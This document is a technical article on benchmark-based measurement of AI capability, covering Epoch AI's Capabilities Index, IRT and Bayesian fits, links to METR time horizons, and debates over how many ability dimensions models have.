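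### Equal difficulty, different slopes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model's ECI has to rise by about 35 points for its expected score on WeirdML to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points for the same change on ARC-AGI.

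In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported an ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A score of 174 is 28.6 points above the difficulty of both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The formula therefore gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.08 × 28.6)), or about 91%, for WeirdML and 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 28.6)), or 99.8%, for ARC-AGI. In the table below, the first three rows are Epoch AI's and the last two follow from the formula.

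| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

These are expected scores, and actual scores could differ. For example, a benchmark with wrong answer labels may have a ceiling well below 99.8%, which the formula doesn't account for. The last two rows also show why the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. The five-point ECI gap between the two record holders corresponds to about four percentage points on WeirdML and half a percentage point on ARC-AGI. Near ECI 145, a five-point gap would correspond to about 10 percentage points on WeirdML and more than 20 on ARC-AGI.

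When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new, very hard benchmark, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates how hard such benchmarks are.

### The Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This gives a single best estimate for each model but no natural measure of uncertainty. To get error bars, they shifted one model's capability until the overall error grew by an arbitrary 5%.

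Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian fit in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the change gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown number and weights each combination of values by how well it accounts for the observed scores. This produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval.

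The fit also needs a rule for how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level, which the fit estimates from the data. If σ_b were 0.10 for both benchmarks in the example, a typical deviation would be 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%. For Claude Fable 5.2 it would be about 6 points on WeirdML and 1 point on ARC-AGI. Scores on a noisy benchmark have less influence on the capability estimates.

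This noise term also includes any variation in scores that a single ability doesn't explain. If one developer's models regularly do better than expected on a coding benchmark, the fit can only treat the excess as noise. The fit also treats the noise on one benchmark as unrelated to the noise on another. If a model does unexpectedly well on five coding benchmarks because it is good at coding, the fit treats the results as five independent pieces of evidence for higher general ability. The 90% interval for the model's ability will then be too narrow, and the estimate will be too high for forecasting its performance on anything other than coding.

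The beta distribution cannot produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 0.001 or 0.999 before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that this choice affects the results. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The zero and unit of the scale are conventions, as in any IRT fit. Epoch AI makes the difficulties add up to zero and fixes the typical slope at 1, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between the two anchors. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be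 equally impressive anywhere on it. This is an assumption built into the formula, as on any IRT scale.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the change of method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The change also let them estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, which they put at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. Both figures refer to C, the general capability, rather than to performance on a particular benchmark, and both assume that a single C exists.

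### How well one number accounts for the scores

Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They calculated these figures on the same scores they used to fit the model. For example, a score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, helped set the capability, difficulty and slope used to predict that same score. With only about five scores for each free parameter, R² could be considerably higher than it would be on new scores.

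The paper's appendix includes a held-out test. It uses 10-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the data, predicts it from the rest, and repeats this until every tenth has been hidden once. The results table lists an R² of 0.864 and a mean squared error of 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. The table's caption covers both ordinary fits and cross-validation without separating them, but the listed error is almost certainly the held-out one. The table also lists the AIC and BIC, which combine the error on the fitted data with a penalty for each fitted parameter. Under their usual formulas, both imply a squared error of about 0.005 on the fitted data, or a typical miss of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 on hidden scores.

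A held-out error of 10 points is respectable for a method with one number per model. The R² of 0.864 is less informative than it seems. Together with the squared error, it implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, and much of that spread probably comes from pooling easy and hard benchmarks. The figures of 0.71 and 0.81 apply within single benchmarks, so pooling doesn't inflate them, but they aren't held out. Ho and colleagues don't report a held-out R² within benchmarks, which would be the most direct evidence that the capability number, rather than differences in benchmark difficulty, explains the accuracy of the predictions.

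The cross-validation also covers only calibrated benchmarks, because the method needs other models' results on a benchmark to make a useful prediction of a hidden score. This test shows that the method can predict missing scores on known benchmarks.

In the same appendix, Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It did about equally well, with an R² of 0.868, so the case for one ability doesn't depend on the exact formula. But the data provide little evidence about which curve is right near 0% and 100%, and today's strongest models are all expected to score near 100% on older benchmarks.

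The largest errors follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers specialise, and they cite an analysis by a colleague who nicknamed the Claude profile "Claudiness". A forecaster using one number may therefore make errors in the same direction for a particular developer across similar benchmarks, and averaging over more of those benchmarks won't remove them. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

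Ho and colleagues also checked how much the scale depends on the choice of benchmarks. They dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated how fast the best models were improving. The median was 0.54 units a year on the paper's original scale, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This supports the index as a measure of the overall trend, but it is weaker support for any one model's estimate, because errors for single models can cancel out in a trend.

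A second check is closer to a test of transfer. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately on 9 recent benchmarks whose results leading developers had publicised and 10 whose results they had not. If developers were training for the publicised benchmarks, their models should look stronger on them. The two sets gave similar estimates on average, differing by 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress, which was within the range that random splits produced. But this is again an average, so a model that looked stronger on one set could offset a model that looked weaker on it.

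### The comparison with task length

A stronger test uses a measure left out of the fit. The evaluation group METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. Ho and colleagues drew a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random 60% of the models that had both measures. When they tested the line on the other 40%, the R² was 0.85.

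The fitted line, with the horizon in minutes, is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 corresponds to about 3 hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. The two ECI anchors are 0.84 units apart on that scale, so a doubling corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

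Most single benchmarks predicted METR's horizons less well than the general index did. Of the 38, only 18 had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, so a forecaster would have done better by predicting the same horizon for every model. The SWE-Bench Verified result is odd because both the benchmark and the horizon measure software tasks, but these comparisons rest on few models. Six benchmarks beat the general index, including FrontierMath with 0.97, but none of the six had more than 13 models. The index had about twice as many, which would leave around ten for the test, so its R² of 0.85 might have been noticeably different with another random split.

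A more serious doubt is that newer models tend to have both higher capabilities and longer horizons, so the two measures would agree to some extent even if they had nothing else in common. Suppose that release date explained 92% of the variation in capability and 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and that the remaining variation in the two was unrelated. The R² between them would be 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, which is the reported figure. Knowing a model's capability would then not improve a forecast of its horizon based on its release date.

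The true shares may well be lower. Ho and colleagues don't report how well release date alone predicts the horizon, so their result doesn't show how much of the 0.85 release date explains. Epoch AI has cautioned that wide gaps in release dates inflate correlations between benchmarks, and gives METR's horizons as an example. But scores on single benchmarks also rise over time, and most of them predicted the horizon less well than the index did. Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging out noise and covering a wider range of models than any one benchmark can.

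The best evidence would come from models that depart from the trend of capability rising with release date. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 with a capability of 2.09, below the 2.28 of OpenAI's o1, released the previous December. A forecast from release dates would give GPT-4.5 a longer horizon than o1, while a forecast from capability would reverse that order. With enough such pairs, an analyst could tell the two explanations apart.

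A later comparison has an even higher R² but the same weakness. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which adds results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the values off a published chart and fits a straight line relating them to the logarithm of METR's horizon. The R² is above 0.99, but it measures the fit to the same points used to draw the line. The line forecasts horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not have confirmed the second forecast with the tasks it had then, because the longest took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. The corresponding forecasts for tasks completed 80% of the time, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, were within the range METR could measure.

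Equal increases in METR's time horizon also don't always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using IRT to estimate how hard each task was for AI and comparing that with how long it took people. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that took people about 2 minutes and tasks that took them about 30. Outside that range, it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the ECI measures the same ability, the number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon can be constant only on average. A model would gain several doublings for a few points between about 2 and 30 minutes, and would need more points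 for each doubling after that.

### From easy items to hard ones

A more controlled test of one ability comes from models in training. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from the amount of computation used to train it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combine them with IRT in two steps. They found that ability θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, so they estimate that line first. They then turn ability into a benchmark score by averaging the two-parameter formula over the benchmark's items:

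θ = a × log(computation) + b

expected score = average over items of 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

Here d is an item's slope and z is its difficulty. In principle, the same θ can go into the formula for a different set of items.

The data came from 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from 10 benchmarks. The models had 4 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Checkpoints from 5 mixtures were used to estimate the item difficulties and slopes, and checkpoints from the other 20 served as the new models. The preferred version of the method uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, rather than whether its answer is right, and fits that probability with a beta distribution much as the ECI does. This captures improvements that right-or-wrong scoring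 would miss, such as when a model moves from 30% to 45% on the correct option but still picks a wrong one.

To test transfer, Truong and colleagues divided each benchmark into easy and hard items. They estimated each checkpoint's ability from its answers to the easy items alone, then used that estimate to predict how performance on the hard items would grow with training. The predicted curves followed the actual ones closely. Abilities estimated on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted the curve for ARC Challenge, a separate benchmark of harder questions from the same source.

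Truong and colleagues repeated the exercise on a smaller scale with 12 language models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 attempts at each question. This time they predicted the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a 20% chance per attempt has a 67% chance in five attempts. Abilities estimated on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, predicted results on the 2025 edition well. They call this part of the evidence preliminary.

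These results are good evidence for a single ability that spans different levels of difficulty. If easy and hard science questions had required different abilities, scores on the easy ones would have been a poor guide to scores on the hard ones. However, these checkpoints make a single ability easier to find. They come from one family of small models, many are the same model at different stages of training, and more training tends to make a model better at everything. They also lack a difference found among commercial models, whose developers set out to make some good at coding and others good at images.

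Truong and colleagues say that ability estimates transfer only if both sets of items measure the same thing. They suggest two grounds for believing that they do. One is design, as when the makers of ARC wrote its two parts to test the same scientific reasoning at different levels. The other is to estimate earlier models' abilities separately on each benchmark and compare the results. The correlation was 0.99 between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge and 0.80 between the two editions of AIME. In the larger study, ability estimates from most of the 10 benchmarks agreed closely. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions known to give noisy results. Truong and colleagues take the general agreement as a hint that transfer may work more widely, but they advise checking earlier models first when two benchmarks have no obvious similarity.

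Agreement between abilities isn't always enough to predict which training mixtures will produce the best large model. The method failed to do so on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to items that are nearly all alike in difficulty and slope, so each answer provides little information about ability. The method also needs item difficulties estimated from earlier models' answers, which restricts it to established benchmarks. Truong and colleagues warn that difficulties measured under one test procedure may not hold under another. Checking whether abilities agree also requires earlier results, because some models must have already been tested on both benchmarks.

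## The case for several statistical dimensions

A second ability could capture patterns that Ho and colleagues' single number missed, such as Claude models' weakness at identifying where photographs were taken. Some researchers therefore estimate several abilities for each AI model. They use a statistical fit to find the few factors that best account for the scores, without naming the skills in advance, then look at which benchmarks load on each factor. They expect these factors to predict scores on other benchmarks better than a single number does, but they have disagreed from the start about how many factors there are.

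### Three early answers

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language tests. Three factors together explained 82% of the variance. Tasks that involve understanding or summarising text loaded mainly on the first factor. Tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text loaded on the second, and mathematics and pattern-matching tasks loaded on the third.

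Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor like the one psychologists find in people, who tend to do well on one mental test if they do well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that Ilić and Gignac found one that explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac argue that a reliable general factor would justify giving each model an overall score.

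Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, focused more on forecasting. They used principal component analysis to compress standard benchmark scores into a few capability numbers, then fitted a separate formula to predict performance on each harder task from those numbers. They assumed that capabilities rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability.

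### Why the counts differ

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. The tasks in Burnell and colleagues' study had an average correlation of 0.56. An index that weights all 27 tasks equally would capture (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27, or about 58%, of the variance, and the first principal component must capture at least as much. Burnell and colleagues then rotated their factors, a standard step that makes factors easier to interpret by redistributing the shared variance among them. After rotation, the three factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The factors were still correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning. Another analyst could have described the same data as one general ability plus some narrower ones.

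The case for a second ability also depends on which tests the analyst includes. Few leaderboards include raw text prediction, which accounts for most of the second factor. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at −0.50 with this factor and 0.44 with the reasoning factor. A single ability score can't represent changes in opposite directions, so a table with both kinds of test needs at least two. Without the text-prediction tests, there is much less need for the second.

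A third influence is the range of models. Suppose a table has two mathematics tests and two coding tests. On each test, 80% of the variance comes from general strength, 10% from skill in the subject and 10% from the test itself. An analyst then keeps only models of similar strength, which cuts the variance from general strength to a sixteenth and leaves the other two sources unchanged.

| | All models | Models of similar strength |
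|---|---|---|
| Correlation between tests in the same subject | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between tests in different subjects | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Variance explained by first component | 87.5% | 50% |
| Variance explained by second component | 7.5% | 30% |

A common rule keeps every component that explains more than one test's share of the variance, which is 25% here. It keeps one component for the full set of models and two for the similar models, although mathematics and coding are equally distinct in both cases.

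Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in the early studies was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, because their models differed enormously in size. Kearns proposes a structure in which size raises several separate capabilities, which then produce the scores, with some measurement error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, this structure removed the dominant factor and fitted better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately than a method like Ruan and colleagues'. Kearns attributes the difference to that method's principal components, which absorb the noise and quirks of the observed benchmarks along with the capabilities.

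Small samples make any count of dimensions uncertain. With 29 models, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.77. That interval assumes the models are independent, but many of these were different sizes or versions of the same model. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their three-factor fit was poor by the usual statistical standards. They reran the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and again found factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, though a few tasks moved between them.

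### Six structures on one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on a single dataset of answers from more than 4,000 models to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted each structure to hundreds of random samples of items. The fit index in the table below measures how well a structure reproduces the correlations between items, from 0 (no better than assuming all items are unrelated) to 1 (perfect). The last two columns show results for held-out answers.

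| Structure | Factors | Fit index | AUC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 6 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general ability acting through benchmark abilities | 7 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 6 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 7 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
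| A general ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 7 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The last structure is the most flexible and reproduces the correlations best, but it predicts much worse than the fifth. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer the fifth structure, a bifactor model, in which every item draws on the general ability and on one ability specific to its benchmark.

The first row shows that the AUC column is limited evidence about transfer. A structure that assumes no connection between benchmarks can't use one benchmark to predict another, yet it does almost as well as the bifactor model. The held-out answers must therefore come largely from benchmarks where the fit already included other answers by the same AI model. These results support using extra abilities to predict new items on a familiar benchmark, which is easier than predicting results on a benchmark the AI model hasn't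 taken.

Hardy and colleagues also checked how much of the better fit came from flexibility alone. They shuffled the items among the six benchmarks, so that each "benchmark ability" covered a random set of items, then refitted the structures. The bifactor model's fit index fell from 0.843 to 0.797, still above the 0.760 for a model with a single general ability. Close to half of its advantage over the single-ability model remained after the shuffle.

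Some of the extra abilities respond to training in ways the general one does not. Hardy and colleagues found that the general ability rose strongly with model size, while the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, did not. Models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval ability and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, though the MuSR estimate was much less stable. As in Burnell and colleagues' data, the same tuning went with a gain on one ability and a loss on another. The data are observational, so the tuning may not have caused these differences. Hardy and colleagues also note that bifactor models exaggerate the general factor in data on people, and that nobody has established whether they do so for AI models.

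### The WILD dataset and the nested model

Krumdick and colleagues directly tested prediction across tasks. Their dataset, WILD, covers 65 models from 26 organisations and 109,564 items from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. Every model answered every item in the same testing software, for a total of about 7.1 million answers.

In these data, one factor explained almost 70% of the variance. To decide how many more to keep, Krumdick and colleagues compared each component with those from random numbers in a table of the same shape. Up to three components in total explained more than chance would. They therefore gave each model three abilities, one general and two unnamed:

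P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θg + k1θ1 + k2θ2 − b)))

The general ability θg counts fully in every item, but the loadings k1 and k2 on θ1 and θ2 vary from item to item. Suppose two models both have a general ability of 1, but θ1 is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. On an item with a slope and difficulty of 1, k1 = 0.5 and k2 = 0, the first model has a 50% chance of success and the second 73%. On an item with both loadings at zero, the two models have the same chance.

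This is the nested version of MIRT, so called because it contains a one-ability model. The procedure fits both the full formula and a version with only the general ability to the answers, and favors parameters that fit both well. This discourages the use of the extra abilities where the general ability is enough, which makes the estimates steadier when a new model has answered only a few items.

For a new model, the procedure starts from the earlier models' average abilities and how those abilities vary together, and updates the estimates after each answer. It then chooses the next item to minimize the uncertainty of its predictions on the target tasks. This is possible because the difficulties, slopes and loadings of the target tasks' items are already known.

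The mean absolute error on 112 held-out tasks fell from just under 7 percentage points after 16 answers to under 6 after 128, over 20 random splits into 55 training models and 10 test models. Both figures include up to about 3.5 points of sampling noise in the tasks' actual scores. Because independent errors add in squares, removing that noise would lower the two errors to about 6 and 5 points. Eight times as many answers improved the predictions by only about one point, and much of the remaining error probably comes from differences between models that three abilities can't represent.

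### One ability, three abilities or a regression

With only 16 answers, the nested model had little advantage over one-dimensional IRT. It did much better on mathematics problems but worse on SQuAD, a reading test. With 128 answers, the nested model had the lower error on every task. Its advantage also grew when the same number of observed answers came from a wider range of tasks.

The advantage largely disappears within a single benchmark. When Krumdick and colleagues predicted new items from a task the AI model had already started, the errors after 128 answers were 3.38 points for the nested model and 3.41 for the single-ability model. If AI models have several abilities, we should expect this result, because items within one task draw on much the same mixture of skills and a single number can summarise performance on them. Other tasks may draw on a different mixture.

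The benefit also varied by model, so an average improvement doesn't guarantee an improvement for a particular new model. The extra abilities greatly reduced the error for Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist and the hardest model to predict. With 128 answers, they helped for almost every model, but the single ability did much better for Microsoft's phi-4.

The best number of abilities depended on how much the forecaster knew about the new model. In a version without the nested design, two abilities worked well when there were few tasks and answers but poorly when there were many, while more than three worked well when there were many. Part of the dispute over the number of factors may not have a single resolution, because each extra ability improves predictions only when there are enough answers to estimate it.

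Krumdick and colleagues also compared the nested model with their regression baseline, which estimates no abilities. Regression did best when all the answers came from one task. It also overtook the nested model at 1,024 selected items. With that many answers, a three-number summary probably discards details that help with particular tasks.

This baseline has an advantage because it fits a new formula for every target and every set of observed items, whereas an ability estimate can be reused for any calibrated task. The nested model is the better choice for someone with a few dozen answers and a hundred tasks to predict. Someone with a thousand answers and results from earlier models has less reason to estimate abilities.

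### How new the held-out tasks were

All 112 held-out tasks were calibrated targets, new only to the test models. Extra abilities help only if the forecaster knows which items draw on them, so the nested model would have one disadvantage on an uncalibrated target. The forecaster would have to guess two loadings for each item, in addition to the difficulty and slope that a one-ability model also requires.

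Krumdick and colleagues also divided the tasks at random into observed tasks and targets, and many of the tasks are similar. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, supplies 57 of the 163 tasks, one for each subject, and 39 of these have at least the 128 items needed for scoring. If 16 of the 128 scoreable tasks are drawn at random as the observed ones, they will include about 5 MMLU subjects on average, leaving about 34 among the targets. Many of the predictions therefore use results on some MMLU exams to predict results on others in the same format. A harder test would hold out all the coding tasks, or all the mathematics tasks, and predict results on them from all the other tasks.

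The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as all the leading models now do. An appendix describes a small test with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that used 8 tasks to predict another 8. The error didn't grow noticeably when the model used its reasoning, but one model and eight targets are too few to show how well the method works for reasoning models in general. Krumdick and colleagues also point out that their items are mostly short questions with clear answers, so the estimates may leave out abilities needed for long tasks with many steps.

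### BenchPress and published scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos cover newer models, though with benchmark totals in place of item-level answers. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the table. At least 51 of the models are reasoning models. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the missing scores. It first applies the transformation log(s / (100 − s)) to each percentage score s, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100, and puts every benchmark on a common scale. It then predicts:

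score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u1v1 + u2v2

Each model has its own values of u1 and u2, and each benchmark has its own values of v1 and v2. As in the ECI, each model also gets one number for its overall strength. The last two terms allow a model to do better on some kinds of benchmark than on others.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a model's scores depend largely on two numbers. They hid some scores and tried different numbers of factors in a simpler method with no separate model offset, and two factors gave the lowest error. The predictor they adopted adds the offset, so it uses three numbers per model, as the nested model does. They also report that two components explain over 90% of the variance in each complete section of the table they examined. This is weaker evidence, because the sections are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models, and 6 models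 can't differ in more than 5 independent ways.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed the table and looked for its main components. The first was a general component on which all 133 benchmarks loaded in the same direction. The second separated long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web-search tasks. Epoch AI also found a general component and a smaller second one in its principal component analysis.

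With half of a model's scores hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. A few errors were much larger, which raises a mean but has little effect on a median, so this figure can't be compared directly with Krumdick and colleagues' mean error. A leaderboard completed with predicted scores put pairs of models in the right order 92% of the time when they were at least five points apart on a benchmark.

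Two other results understate the error. With known scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the median error was 3.93 points. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. They also counted known scores this way in a test on 27 newly released models, where BenchPress could use only models released earlier. In that test, the median error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, a third of the errors are zero by definition. The median over all 30 is then roughly the 25th percentile of the 20 real predictions, so about three-quarters of those predictions have errors larger than that median.

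BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table. The typical error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times that for the easiest. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target model's, the errors grew. Removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect. Likewise, removing the benchmarks most correlated with the target benchmark increased the errors, but removing those in the same subject category had no detectable effect. This supports learning the factors from data, since subject labels added little to what the correlations already provided.

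It also exposes a weakness that any learned factors share, which is that they describe only how earlier models differed from one another. If a developer produces a model with a new kind of specialisation, no existing factor represents it, and predictions will be worst for the model that a single number describes least well. Forecasters can get some warning from a second predictor, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained to estimate each forecast's likely error from the disagreement between methods and the amount of related data. The 20% of forecasts it rated safest had a median error of only 1.83 points.

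Information outside the table can also improve predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 4.70 points with model and benchmark names hidden and 3.50 with them visible. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-5.5 having memorized published results.

### A four-axis version of the ECI

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended its Bayesian index from one ability to four and included groups of people as test-takers. The human results were the clearest reason for the change. Most people find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single ability score can't rank people and those models correctly on both tests.

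The researchers chose names for the four axes after seeing which benchmarks loaded on them. Abstract puzzles defined the first, which they called fluid intelligence. Science questions defined the second, long practical tasks the third, and older question-answering tests the fourth. When they predicted each score from the rest, the four-axis model was far more accurate than a single-ability model. But this comparison included the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy, and a single scale is bound to fail on those. It doesn't show how much four abilities would improve predictions among AI models alone.

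The data were too sparse to determine four abilities without further assumptions. Only 6% of the table was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four numbers. Repeated runs of the same fit produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first was a partial ranking of the human groups, in which domain experts, for example, are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis. The second was a mild expectation that each new model in a family improves on the last. With only the first assumption, the runs still split between two sets of axes. Adding the second made them agree, and the fit with both assumptions predicted left-out scores better than the fit with neither.

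The axes can still describe the newest models poorly. Nobody had run the tests that define the question-answering axis on a leading model since about mid-2024, so the estimated positions of current models on that axis come mostly from statistical assumptions.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a different solution. The axes were the same and the leading AI models barely moved, but the positions of the human groups and 18 older or smaller models changed. In the majority solution, the best AI models had probably passed the average person on the fluid-intelligence axis by the late summer of 2026, but in the minority solution they had not. The estimated dates for AI overtaking other human groups moved by months or years. Both solutions fit the observed scores equally well, so the scores alone could not determine which placement of the human groups was right.

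## The case for listing the skills each item needs

Forecasters estimate an item's loadings from which models answered it correctly, so they can't use learned factors to predict results on an item that no model has answered. Some researchers instead list the skills an item requires, estimate each AI model's strength in those skills from other items, and compare that strength with the item's requirements. In principle, this lets them make a separate prediction for each item on an uncalibrated target.

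The ADeLe Team, a research group that grades test items by the skills they demand, also objects that learned factors miss any skill that all current models have or all lack, even if a future benchmark depends on it. The team argues that factor analysis suits people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI models change every few months, which the team considers a main reason some studies found one factor and others found three. A list of skills written in advance stays the same when new models arrive. But the list could be wrong, and whoever labels the items could misjudge which skills they need, so the case for the list depends on how well it predicts performance.

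### Thirty-five mathematical skills

The most direct test of this idea is a study of 41 models by Zhang and colleagues. They used a language model to identify the knowledge and reasoning required by every item in three mathematics benchmarks. The language model then sorted these suggestions into a hierarchy, which experts reviewed in full. The final list has 22 kinds of knowledge, such as polynomials and probability, and 13 cognitive skills, such as breaking a problem into simpler parts. A language model then marked whether each item needs each skill, and experts checked a random 10% of these labels. The labels form a Q-matrix of ones and zeros, with a row for each item and a column for each of the 35 skills.

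The statistical model is a neural-network version of multidimensional IRT, adapted from a system for diagnosing what students know. Each AI model has an ability a between 0 and 1 for every skill. Each item has a difficulty d for every skill, also between 0 and 1, and a single slope s. For skill k, the model calculates

x_k = q_k × (a_k − d_k) × s

where q_k is 1 if the Q-matrix marks the skill as needed and 0 if it doesn't. A small neural network converts the 35 values of x into a chance of success. None of its weights can be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the prediction.

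Zhang and colleagues estimate the abilities, difficulties, slopes and network weights together from right and wrong answers on the source benchmark. They have no such answers for the target benchmark, so they give all its items a neutral difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 1. If an AI model has an ability of 0.8 in algebra and 0.4 in geometry, x is 0.3 for an item that needs only algebra and −0.1 for one that needs only geometry, so the model has a higher predicted chance of answering the algebra item correctly. Two items with the same skill labels always get the same prediction, even if one is a school exercise and the other is an olympiad problem.

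The neutral values also have an odd side effect. If a model's ability in some skill is above 0.5, adding that skill to an item's requirements adds a positive number to the network's input, so the predicted chance of a correct answer can only rise or stay the same. For a model with every ability above 0.5, the network will therefore predict that an item needing algebra and geometry is at least as easy as one needing only algebra, even though an extra requirement usually makes a problem harder.

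### Six benchmark pairs

In the easier of two tests, Zhang and colleagues fitted the abilities on 90% of a benchmark's items and predicted results on the other 10%. Averaged over ten random splits, each AI model's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89. The average across models was about 0.85 on each benchmark.

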